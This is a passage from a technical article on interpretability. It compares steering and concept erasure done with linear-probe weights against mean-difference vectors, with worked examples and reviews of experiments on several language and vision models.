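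Three possible readers for the two-channel example show what this reply depends on. The first two result columns give the change in each reader's output for the two steps that change the probe's score by 3, and the last two give it for steps of length 1.

| Reader | Step (3, 0) | Step (0.6, 1.2) | Length 1 along Δμ | Length 1 along w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.89 |
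| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.24 |

A network that uses only channel 1 responds better to adding the mean difference than to adding the probe's weights. A reader of channel 2 alone has the same average output for both classes, so its output should not change with the concept, but adding the probe's weights shifts it by 3.1 standard deviations. For a reader parallel to w, the two additions have the same effect when matched on probe score, and the weights have more than twice the effect per unit length.

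Adding the mean difference Δμ, which is (3, 0), changes the output of any linear reader r by r·Δμ. This is exactly the average difference in that output between the classes, so every linear reader gets the change that normally accompanies the concept. Adding the probe's weights w guarantees this only for readers parallel to w, and can even have no effect on a reader that depends heavily on the concept. For example, the average output of the reader (2, −1) differs by 6 between the classes, but steering with w doesn't change it because (2, −1) is perpendicular to w. Fel and colleagues use the same product to define when a linear output ignores a concept, which requires r to be perpendicular to the pattern, not to the probe's weights.

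A real layer contains thousands of readers, so some may cancel noise as the probe does while others respond to the distractor. For each concept and layer, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds the directions with the largest downstream effect, measured at the token itself and the next seven positions, and trains a probe whose weights must stay within those directions. These restricted probes steer substantially better than ordinary ones, particularly in early and middle layers, while their median accuracy falls only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Much of an ordinary probe's weight vector therefore seems to lie where later layers hardly respond, which counts against the idea that their readers are parallel to w. We can't tell from this result whether the discarded weights were cancelling noise or were mostly estimation error.

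Even if every later component responded only to the activation's projection onto the probe's weights w, the best steering vector v would depend on what we limit. For a given length, adding w has the largest effect. If we instead limit how unusual the activation becomes, measured by √(vᵀΣ_W⁻¹v), adding the mean difference has the largest effect.

These calculations also assume that later layers read the activation linearly, but real layers are nonlinear. Many language models rescale the activation to a standard length before each block uses it, so a large push along w⊥ shrinks the rest of the block's input. An activation 15 standard deviations from normal in one channel may also have effects that calculations based on ordinary activations cannot predict.

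### The causal inner product

At the end of a language model, we know the readers exactly. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the way such a model chooses its next word. The model has a vector g for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to e^(h·g), where h is the final activation. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore

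h·(g_queen − g_king).

If other pairs, such as "woman" and "man", differ in the same direction, that direction is the reading direction for the concept. Unlike a probe's weights, it doesn't depend on a labelled dataset. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could use gender as evidence, but a direction obtained from word pairs would not.

A good steering vector should change the target concept without changing others. Park and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely without the other, as gender and capitalisation can. A concept's steering vector must have a positive dot product with that concept's reading direction and a dot product of zero with the reading direction of every causally separable concept.

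An invented two-dimensional example shows why the reading direction itself may fail this test. The reading direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for capitalisation. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both outputs by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender output by 1 and leaves the capitalisation output unchanged. The −1 in this steering vector prevents a side effect on the capitalisation output. A −1 in a probe's weights may look the same, but it cancels noise in the probe's own score.

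Park and colleagues obtain steering vectors from the formula

v = Cov(g)⁻¹r,

where r is the reading direction and Cov(g) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. They assume that, for a word picked at random, the values of causally separable concepts are unrelated. The *causal inner product* of two reading directions r and r′ is rᵀCov(g)⁻¹r′, and it should be zero for causally separable concepts. These requirements do not determine a unique inner product, and Park and colleagues choose the simplest one that satisfies them. In the invented example, if the word vectors vary independently and equally along the two reading directions, the formula gives (1, −1).

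This differs from Fisher's formula, though the two look similar. We multiply Fisher's weights by the covariance of the activations to get the mean difference, whereas Park and colleagues multiply the reading direction by the inverse covariance of the word vectors to get the direction to add. Given the same reading directions, the two methods agree for every concept only if one covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse of the other, which need not be true.

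They tested the formula on Llama-2-7B. After prompts such as "Long live the", adding the vector for male to female raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king". As they added more of the vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five. They also found that most of 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular to one another under the causal inner product, apart from groups of related concepts. This is weaker support than the steering tests because, according to a forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the same near-perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even between concepts that should not be nearly perpendicular. The criticism does not affect the steering tests.

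Park and colleagues do not cover intermediate layers, where most steering takes place. A vector added there affects the output through all the remaining layers rather than directly through a list of word vectors. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested whether the best reading direction is also the best steering direction. In their experiments, steering worked best with a direction closer to the mean difference.

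It follows from algebra alone that adding w raises the probe's own score, that the squared cosine gives the share of the gap closed at a matched score, and that adding the mean difference shifts every linear readout by the average difference between the classes. Finding out whether probe weights steer badly requires experiments on the network, because that depends on whether later layers cancel the same noise as the probe, whether they respond to the change in the suppressors, and how they handle unusual activations.

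### Removing a concept

Researchers also use probes to remove a concept, for example to find out whether a network needs it. The obvious method is to *project out* the weight vector by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h/|w|²)w.

The old probe then gives every activation the same score, but a new probe may still detect the concept. In the two-channel example, the removal changes the difference between the class means from (3, 0) to (2.4, −1.2). If the noise is Gaussian, a new probe trained on the remaining activations has an error rate of about 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent before the removal. In general, the removal leaves a fraction 1 − cos²θ of the squared distance between the class means, or 91 per cent for a cosine of 0.30.

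Linear removal of a concept is complete when no linear probe can do better than a constant prediction under any convex loss. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens if and only if all classes have the same mean. The "if" direction holds because replacing each score with its class average never increases the average convex loss. When the class means are equal, these average scores are also equal, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the probe.

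Fel and colleagues apply this condition to any method that computes an amount g·h and subtracts that amount of a vector d, with g·d = 1. The class means become equal only if d points along Δμ. The vector g can be chosen more freely. Projecting out the mean difference uses the same direction for both, but LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, reads with the probe's weights and subtracts along the mean difference:

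h′ = h − (w·h/w·Δμ)Δμ,

with h measured from its overall mean. In the two-channel example, this turns (h₁, h₂) into (−2h₂, h₂). Channel 1 now contains only the noise that channel 2 predicts, so it says nothing about the class. Projecting out Δμ would give (0, h₂), which also equalises the means but discards that predictable noise as well. The average squared change to the activation is 2.67 for LEACE and 3.27 for the projection. Among all linear removals that equalise the means, LEACE makes this change as small as possible.

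Experiments on language models show both differences. *Iterative nullspace projection* trains a probe, projects out its weights, and repeats the process. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove 18 part-of-speech categories from activations of BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with a method that ignores the correlations between dimensions. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. If they had used only the method that ignores correlations, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

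A linear score can still help distinguish two classes whose means are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC depends on ranking, not on a convex loss. Suppose every example without the concept scores 0, while 90% of those with it score 1 and the rest score −9. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

Fel and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders already keep the two jobs apart. The encoder's weights detect a feature, the decoder's weights write it back into the activation, and the two sets coincide only when the features' directions are all perpendicular. One can do the same when adding a concept, by using the probe to decide how much to add and the mean difference as the direction. To bring a score s to a target t, the step is

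((t − s)/(w·Δμ))Δμ.

For review C and a target score of 5, this is exactly one mean difference. An activation that already has the target score does not move.

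## Steering experiments that compare probe weights with mean differences

If adding a probe's weights to the activations hardly changes the model's behaviour, the weights may mostly cancel noise, so that most of the step goes into dimensions unrelated to the concept. But the step may also have been too small, the layer may have been the wrong one, or the model may not use the concept. The weights could also reflect estimation error or a *spurious feature*, something that merely accompanies the concept in the training data. A useful control is to add the mean difference from the same data at the same place. If this steers the model, the place was suitable and the model responds to something there.

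### Two experiments on truthfulness

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, ran this comparison on LLaMA-7B. They wanted the model to give more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They steered the outputs of *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. They trained a probe on each head's output, using 5,918 pairs of questions and answers, and selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answer, they added

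ασθ

to the output of each selected head, where θ is the steering direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and α is the strength. They searched for the best α separately for each kind of direction.

| Direction | α | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 31.6% | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 32.3% | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 36.3% | 34.8% | 0.06 |
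| Mean difference | 20 | 45.1% | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The fourth column multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score high by always replying "I have no comment". The side effect is how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Steering with the mean difference raised the combined score by 11.8 points, and steering with the probe weights raised it by 4.3. About 94 per cent of answers were still informative with the mean difference, so its gain did not come from making the model evasive. But its side effect, a divergence of 0.27, was more than four times as large as that of the probe weights. For small pushes, this divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, while the benefit grows roughly in proportion to the strength. Reaching the same divergence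 with the probe weights would take a push 2.1 times as strong, which on this rough estimate would raise their gain to about 9 points. Much of the mean difference's lead could therefore come from a stronger push.

Li and colleagues searched over strengths and chose a weaker push for the probe weights than for the mean difference, which is evidence against that explanation. They also observed that the model tolerated stronger pushes along the mean difference. However, they weighed several scores when choosing a strength, so a stronger push with the probe weights might have produced more truthful answers but worsened other scores more than they would accept.

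The two values of α are not comparable as distances, because they count standard deviations along different directions. In the two-channel example of Haufe and colleagues, the total standard deviation is 1.81 along the mean difference and 0.73 along the probe's weights. With the values of α in the table, the step along the weights would be less than a third as long as the step along the mean difference.

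*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a geometric reason to expect probe weights to steer less well than mean differences. In its example, truth varies along one direction in the activations, and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not perpendicular to it. The mean difference points along the truth direction, but a logistic probe's weights tilt away from it to reduce interference from the other feature. The four reviews from the first section have the same geometry, and their maximum-margin weights are 45 degrees from the mean difference.

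Their alternative, the *mass-mean probe*, uses the mean difference for steering. For reading, it uses Fisher's weights, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and the mean difference on other datasets, where the noise may be different.

To find where to steer, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models a list of statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one without a label. They copied single activations from a prompt with a true final statement into one with a false final statement, and recorded how much the model's answer changed. Some of the most influential activations were over the final statement's last word and closing punctuation. Marks and Tegmark then added each vector to the activations there to make false statements look true, or subtracted it to make true statements look false.

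The test statements were translations between Spanish and English, while the vectors came from other datasets. In the table, 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model treated the steered statements like genuine statements of the opposite kind.

| Training statements | Vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
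| Cities and countries | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same with negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | Logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
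| | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. Its advantage was large in every comparison on the 13-billion-parameter model. On the 70-billion-parameter model it was usually small, and the logistic vector did better in two comparisons. Both vectors were added at the same place in the model, so the difference can't be explained by the choice of place or by the possibility that the model makes no use of anything encoded there.

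### Equal scores give unequal steps

Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the mean activation for false statements gave the same output on its own probe as the mean activation for true statements. For the mass-mean probe, the scaled vector is exactly Δμ. For the logistic probe, it closes only a fraction cos²θ of the gap between the class means, by the squared-cosine rule from the previous section, so the mean difference moved the activations further.

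In the smaller model, the logistic vector from the city statements had 17 per cent of the mean difference's effect in one direction and 21 per cent in the other. If the effect depended only on the distance moved along Δμ, cosines of 0.41 and 0.46 would account for these results. Such values are plausible, since Mehrafarin and Konstas measured even lower median cosines on late layers of other models. A longer step along the logistic weights might then have worked as well, although it would have taken the probe's score beyond its normal range. A low cosine would not by itself show that the weights were cancelling noise, either here or in Mehrafarin and Konstas's measurements.

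This account fits the larger model less well. The larger model's logistic vectors almost completely reversed its judgement of true statements. If only the distance along Δμ mattered, this would require cosines close to 1. Alternatively, the model's later layers may read truth with weights similar to the probe's. The steering effects alone do not show which explanation is correct.

Other ways of setting the strength have the same property. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reflects each activation in a plane perpendicular to the probe's weights, which passes through the mean activation. If u is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and μ is the mean activation, the reflection is

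h′ = h − 2[u·(h − μ)]u.

With classes of equal size, each class average moves to the score of the other class but covers only cos²θ of the gap between the two averages. In tests on 300 examples each, the mean difference was again the most effective direction. This result agrees with Marks and Tegmark, but it does not rule out unequal step sizes as the explanation, because the reflection gives the mean difference the same advantage.

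Emneby and colleagues set the size of the change from natural examples. They copy the part of an activation that lies along a candidate direction from one person's prompt to another's, then check whether the predicted decade of birth changes to match. This avoids having to choose a strength, but the average change in the activation still covers only cos²θ of the gap. An experimenter therefore needs to try several strengths, as Li and colleagues did, to find out whether probe weights can work at all. A fair comparison of the directions also requires measuring the side effect at each strength.

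### Spurious features

Both vectors can contain a spurious feature, so better steering does not prove that a vector represents the intended concept. Marks and Tegmark tested this with vectors from a dataset of text that was neither true nor false. Each passage ended with either LLaMA-13B's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. The mean difference between these two groups should capture how probable a text is, not whether it is true. Steering the 13-billion-parameter model with it nevertheless had an effect of 0.70 from false to true and 0.54 from true to false. The logistic vector from the same data had effects of only 0.05 and 0.08.

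On the translation statements, truth and probability correlated at 0.95 in the larger model, which may be why a vector for probable text worked so well. The probes trained on probable text did worse than chance on some other datasets, and Marks and Tegmark leave open why vectors from such inaccurate probes steered so effectively. Some of the mean difference's success in the main experiment could likewise come from a broad feature that happens to affect answers about truth, and the logistic probe may have removed part of that feature.

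Training on negated statements provides a partial check. The statement "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but the model assigns its ending a high probability. Adding such statements to the city dataset weakened the link between truth and probability, and both vectors then worked better in the smaller model. The logistic vector's effects rose from 0.13 and 0.19 to 0.33 and 0.52, so some of its original weakness seems to have come from the training data. But adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made both vectors worse in that model, which Marks and Tegmark found surprising.

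Researchers in computer vision face the same problem with *concept activation vectors*, which are directions for concepts, usually obtained from the weights of a linear classifier. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, report that Pahde and colleagues formalised the mean difference as an alternative, Pattern-CAV, and found it more robust to noise. That fits the noise-cancellation account, but the mean difference can also be more robust because it doesn't require estimating how thousands of dimensions vary together.

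Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues themselves attribute the problem mainly to spurious features. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on activations from ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with each object and 50 without it. For each object, they collected images without it that the probe classified as positive. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object.

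On new images, the first probes detected their objects with an average accuracy of 81 per cent. The second probes reached 74 per cent, although they were trained without any examples of the object. The average cosine between the two weight vectors was 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the first probes' accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object.

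This conclusion doesn't follow from the similarity alone. Suppose the activations h of images without the object are Gaussian with covariance Σ. Selecting images with a high first-probe score w·h shifts their mean activation along Σw. Fisher's formula multiplies this shift by the inverse covariance, which gives Σ⁻¹Σw = w. (The selected images vary less along the score, but that doesn't change the direction.) The second probe would point in the same direction as the first, whether the first had learned the object, its usual surroundings or accidents of the training sample. Real activations are not Gaussian, and images of suitable rooms or landscapes may well account for many false positives, but identifying them as the cause requires further evidence.

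The comparison shows that accuracy is a poor measure of what a weight vector represents, but it involves only classification, so it does not show how well the vector steers. Estimation error probably also influenced the result, because all 148 training sets were perfectly separable and many different weight vectors could classify each one without mistakes.

### Using large weights to choose what to change

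Researchers can also use a probe's weights to select which parts of an activation to change. Li and colleagues tested this by training one probe on the outputs of all heads together. Its accuracy was 84.4 per cent, compared with 83.3 per cent for the best single-head probe. They then steered the dimensions with the largest absolute weights, using the same number of dimensions as in the 48 heads of their usual method.

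With this selection, 55.3 per cent of the answers were truthful, more than the 45.1 per cent with whole heads. But only about 71 per cent were informative, so the combined score was lower, at 39.2 per cent. The side effect was 1.95, seven times as large as before. These results are consistent with the probe giving large weights to dimensions that have little to do with truth. However, the selected dimensions were scattered over many heads, and changing so many heads at once could disrupt the model even if every dimension carried relevant information.

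In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examine the question with a sparse autoencoder. They asked Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements by answering "True" or "False". They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by the dot product between the probe's direction and each feature's decoder vector. They also ranked the features by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much a small change in a feature affects that preference.

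The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features from the activation and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered either "True" or "False" every time, so the interventions had not made its output incoherent.

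The contrast was smaller when the features were chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other. Shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of the answers, and probe-only features 8.5 per cent. It is also unsurprising that the shared features affected the answer, since one ranking already measured sensitivity. But that ranking is not sufficient by itself, because its top 16 features flipped only 5.4 per cent.

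Noise cancellation is unlikely to explain the weak effect of the probe-only features, because this probe's direction does not come from decoding weights. Tiwari and colleagues adopted a method that regresses the activations on the truth label and on whether the statement contains a negation. This is an encoding model, and the direction it gives is close to a mean difference with negation held constant. Projecting out the whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the direction did affect the answers.

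A more likely explanation is that the dot product does not depend on how active a feature is. Removing a feature that is usually inactive changes little, even if its vector closely matches the probe. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by combining alignment with activity, removing them flipped 17.6 per cent of the answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 most closely aligned features did.

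They also considered a logistic probe, but its most important features depended too much on the ridge penalty, even though its training accuracy was at least 98 per cent at every setting they tried. Of the unpenalised probe's top 30 features, 23 were also in the top 30 at a weak penalty, 18 at a stronger one and only 4 at the strongest.

### The mean difference as a baseline

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) evaluates methods for steering and concept detection separately, on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. The mean difference was among the best methods for detection. For steering, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

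Noise cancellation evidently did not give probes a decisive advantage on these detection tasks. Fisher's formula takes the covariance of the noise into account, but it assumes that the covariance is known. With limited data, the error from estimating the cancelling weights can exceed the benefit of cancelling noise. The steering result shows that the mean difference may be a poor way to control a model even if it outperforms probe weights.

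Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied when mean-difference steering fails in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of language model assistants. Each dataset supplied pairs of activations, one from an answer that matched the behaviour and one from an answer that didn't. Steering was more reliable when the differences within these pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the mean difference.

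These results suggest that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction. If the activation has to change in different ways for different prompts, the average change may not work well for any of them. Probe weights would then fail too, for a reason unrelated to suppressors. Researchers who compare probe weights only with random vectors could easily mistake this for a failure of the probe.

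Li and colleagues found that a second probe, with weights perpendicular to the first probe's, still did better than chance. They took this as a sign that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction. But a noise-cancelling probe can produce the same result when the concept has only one direction. In the two-channel example, projecting out the first probe's weights left enough information for a second probe.

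Braun also compared seven types of prompt for producing the training activations. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. So a large angle between probe weights and the mean difference is not enough to predict that either will steer badly.

### A success and a failure with probe weights

Some probe weights do steer a model's output. Theodoridis and colleagues tested them on six small vision-language models, using their matched street scenes. They averaged the weights of ten probes, converted them back to the activations' original units and scaled the result to length 1. They tried five steering strengths on each test image. They counted a trial as a success if at least one strength changed the relevant part of the description while the rest remained accurate.

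Across the six models, steering a pedestrian or traffic barrel into or out of the description succeeded in 523 of 526 valid cases. Changing which blinker was on, or which side of the road a pedestrian walked on, succeeded in 77 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Changing the number of pedestrians from one to two succeeded in 74 to 98 per cent of cases in five of the models. Steering did not have the expected effect on which way pedestrians and bicycles faced, which the probes had also detected poorly.

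These results show that probe weights can have specific and coherent effects, but Theodoridis and colleagues did not test the mean difference in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the weights are as good. Counting a case as a success if any of five strengths works also raises the success rate. If each strength worked 40 per cent of the time and the outcomes were independent, at least one would work in 92 per cent of cases. Carefully matching the images limits spurious features but leaves plenty of variation between scenes for a probe to cancel.

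In the sixth model, DriveFusionQA, steering changed the number of pedestrians successfully in only 3 of 38 cases, although probes could decode the number from its activations. The model tended to output stock sentences such as "The car is driving forward slowly". Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for driving may have weakened the link between the count and the output. But they did not search thoroughly for the best layer, so the choice of layer could also explain the failures.

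Dalton (2026) reports a much clearer failure in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Dalton trained probes on two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to detect whether a column in an addition problem receives a carry from the column to its right. In each test problem, changing that carry would change exactly one digit of the answer. Dalton moved the activation along the probe's unit-length weight vector until its position along that vector matched the average for the opposite carry, then measured how much the probability of the altered answer rose relative to that of the original answer.

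As a control, Dalton moved the activation the same distance in three random directions perpendicular to the probe. Over 73 problems, the probe's direction had an advantage of 0.004 in log odds for one version of the model and −0.002 for the other. Both confidence intervals included zero, and the larger advantage multiplies the odds by only 1.004. Because the distances were equal, the random directions cannot have done as well merely by moving the activation further. The step may still have been too small, since it had the same squared-cosine limit as in the truthfulness experiments.

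Estimation error is another possibility. Each probe had at most 192 training problems for an activation with 4,096 dimensions. At the end of the prompt, the probes detected incoming carries with an average accuracy of 71 to 74 per cent across layers, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, one of the places where Dalton steered, they did little or no better than guessing.

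Dalton then tried two methods that do not use probe weights. The first, *distributed alignment search*, learns which part of an activation to exchange between two problems by testing the effect on the answer. It selected about half of the activation's dimensions and produced the correctly altered answer in 1.6 per cent of new cases for one version of the model and 12.5 per cent for the other. The second method copied the activations of eight consecutive tokens from a problem with the opposite carry. In its main configuration, it never produced the complete altered answer.

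Since these methods also failed, there is little reason to single out noise-cancelling weights as the cause. The model may spread the carry over more tokens and layers than the interventions covered, represent it nonlinearly, or compute sums without the carry step taught in school. The methods could also have failed for separate reasons. Adding the mean difference at the same layers and tokens would help test the probe direction more specifically. If the mean difference changed the answer and the probe weights did not, even after a search over strengths, this would show that the model responds to carry information there, and researchers could then examine the probe's weights as the possible cause.

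## How regularisation moves a probe toward the mean difference

Most of the steering experiments above compare one set of probe weights with one mean difference. The ridge penalty λ determines where a probe lies in the continuous range of directions between the two. Researchers can vary λ to measure how reading and steering change as a probe cancels less noise.

### The path from one vector to the other

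Adding a ridge penalty, λ|w|², to the within-class variance that Fisher's discriminant minimises gives, by the same argument as before,

(Σ_W + λI)w = kΔμ, and therefore w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where ∝ means "points in the same direction as". For a tiny λ this is Fisher's formula, with full cancellation. When λ is much larger than the noise variance in every direction, Σ_W hardly matters and w_λ points along Δμ.

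Adding λI to Σ_W has exactly the same effect on the weights as adding independent noise of variance λ to every dimension. The covariances that make cancellation possible stay the same, but each suppressor becomes a noisier copy of the distractor, so its best weight shrinks. In the two-channel example of Haufe and colleagues, the useless channel gets 0.30/(0.15 + λ) times the weight of the useful one. Suppose a step along the weights changes the score by the normal amount. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the class means that step closes.

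| λ | Weight on channel 2 | Errors | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.585 | 0.41 | 4.7% | 86% |
| 5.85 | 0.05 | 6.6% | almost 100% |
| very large | 0 | 6.9% | 100% |

A least-squares probe with a ridge penalty belongs to the same family, because the total covariance it uses differs from Σ_W only by a term along Δμ. The weights of a logistic probe follow a somewhat different path as the penalty grows, but a very heavy penalty also turns them toward the mean difference.

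### Weights that come from chance

A large weight on an unrelated direction does not have to come from noise cancellation. Emneby and colleagues show this for regression probes by rotating the axes to the principal components of the activations. The coordinates along these components are uncorrelated, so the probe's weight on each one can be worked out separately. Let z be an example's coordinate along one component and f its target value, both measured from their means. The probe minimises the sum of (wz − f)² over n examples, plus λw². Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

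w = covariance/(variance + λ/n).

The covariance is between z and f, and the variance is of z. Here λ is divided by n because the loss is a sum over the examples, not an average.

In a finite sample, even a component z with no relation to the target f has some covariance with it. The typical size of this chance covariance is σ_zσ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of z and f. Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance σ_z², so its typical size is σ_f/(σ_z√n). The less the activations vary along a component, the larger its typical chance weight.

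Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a variance of 1. A component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target gets a weight of 0.6/4 = 0.15. An unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight with a magnitude of about 1.1, seven times as large. With λ = 10,000, λ/n is 1.25, which reduces the first weight only to 0.11 but the second to 0.00009.

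Noise cancellation also tends to put large weights on low-variance directions. In the two-channel example, after rotation, the axis with the smaller noise variance gets six times the weight of the other. But the class means really differ along that axis, by 3.7 standard deviations of its noise, so its weight does not shrink as we collect more data. A weight that arises by chance does shrink, in proportion to 1/√n. A ridge penalty reduces both kinds of weight, so better steering after adding one does not show that cancellation was the problem.

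### Telling the two apart

Emneby and colleagues suggest checking whether a covariance is due to chance by comparing it with its standard error and by measuring it again on new prompts. For their birth-year probe on Llama-2-7B, they used half of the prompts to find the 4,096 principal components and the other half to measure each component's covariance with birth year. The covariance was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the components.

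Chance alone would leave about 11 components outside that range, so most of the 120 outside it must have a real relation to birth year. Some of the components inside it may also be related to birth year. With 4,000 prompts, three standard errors correspond to a correlation of 0.047. If each of the 3,976 components inside the range had a true correlation of 0.01, together they would account for 40 per cent of the variance in birth year.

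A probe's error on new data measures the combined effect of all its weights. Emneby and colleagues trained the probes on 80 per cent of the prompts and tested them on the rest, with birth year rescaled to a variance of 1. The unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on the test prompts, so much of its weight was fitting chance patterns. The error of a ridge probe with the penalty that worked best for interventions rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

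Some of it was probably real, though. For Gaussian data, a standard result is that an unpenalised regression with d weights and n training examples has an average error of σ²(1 − d/n) on the training data and about σ²n/(n − d) on new data, where σ² is the error of the best possible weights. With 6,400 training prompts and 4,096 weights, the observed training error of 0.05 and new-data error of 0.38 both imply a σ² of about 0.14. On this estimate, an unpenalised probe with unlimited data would have half the error of the ridge probe, so the penalty must have removed useful weights along with those that arose by chance.

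Another check is to retrain the probe on different samples. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random fifth of their labelled data, trained a logistic probe on the rest, and compared the weight vectors. The median cosine was 0.90 when they tuned λ and 0.81 with a fixed penalty. Any two of these samples share about four fifths of their examples. By the same rough calculation as for the 150 probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas, weights due entirely to chance would have a cosine of about 0.8, so the weights with the fixed penalty may be mostly chance. Training on samples with no examples in common would show more clearly how much of the weights is due to chance.

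### Reading and steering along the path

Sadeghi and Becker measured how well the directions w_λ read and steer truthfulness on TruthfulQA and sentiment on Yelp reviews in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. In each model they chose a layer slightly before the middle, computed Δμ and Σ_W from half of the data and tested on the other half. They tried Δμ itself and 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average noise variance per dimension. In the two-channel example, τ would be 0.585. It is about 0.01 in LLaMA but 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so λ has to be expressed as a multiple of τ.

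For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they cut each review after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones. They compared all directions at the same level of side effects, which they measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Li and colleagues did, but on 200 Wikipedia sentences. The steering was weak, with the divergence set at 0.001 to 0.003, roughly a hundredth of what Li and colleagues found for the mean difference.

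Reading worked best near λ = τ, where test AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98. At Δμ, they fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. In all six combinations of model and concept, the near-best values of λ for steering were closer to Δμ than those for reading.

The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of Δμ. In the "best λ" columns, λ was selected on one half of the test data and its effect was measured on the other half.

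| Concept | Model | λ = τ | Best λ | λ = τ, matched texts | Best λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| | Qwen | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

In the main experiment, the best truthfulness probe steered 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as Δμ. The best sentiment probe, at τ or 3τ depending on the model, had 0.99 to 1.11 times the effect of Δμ. Intermediate directions steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than Δμ.

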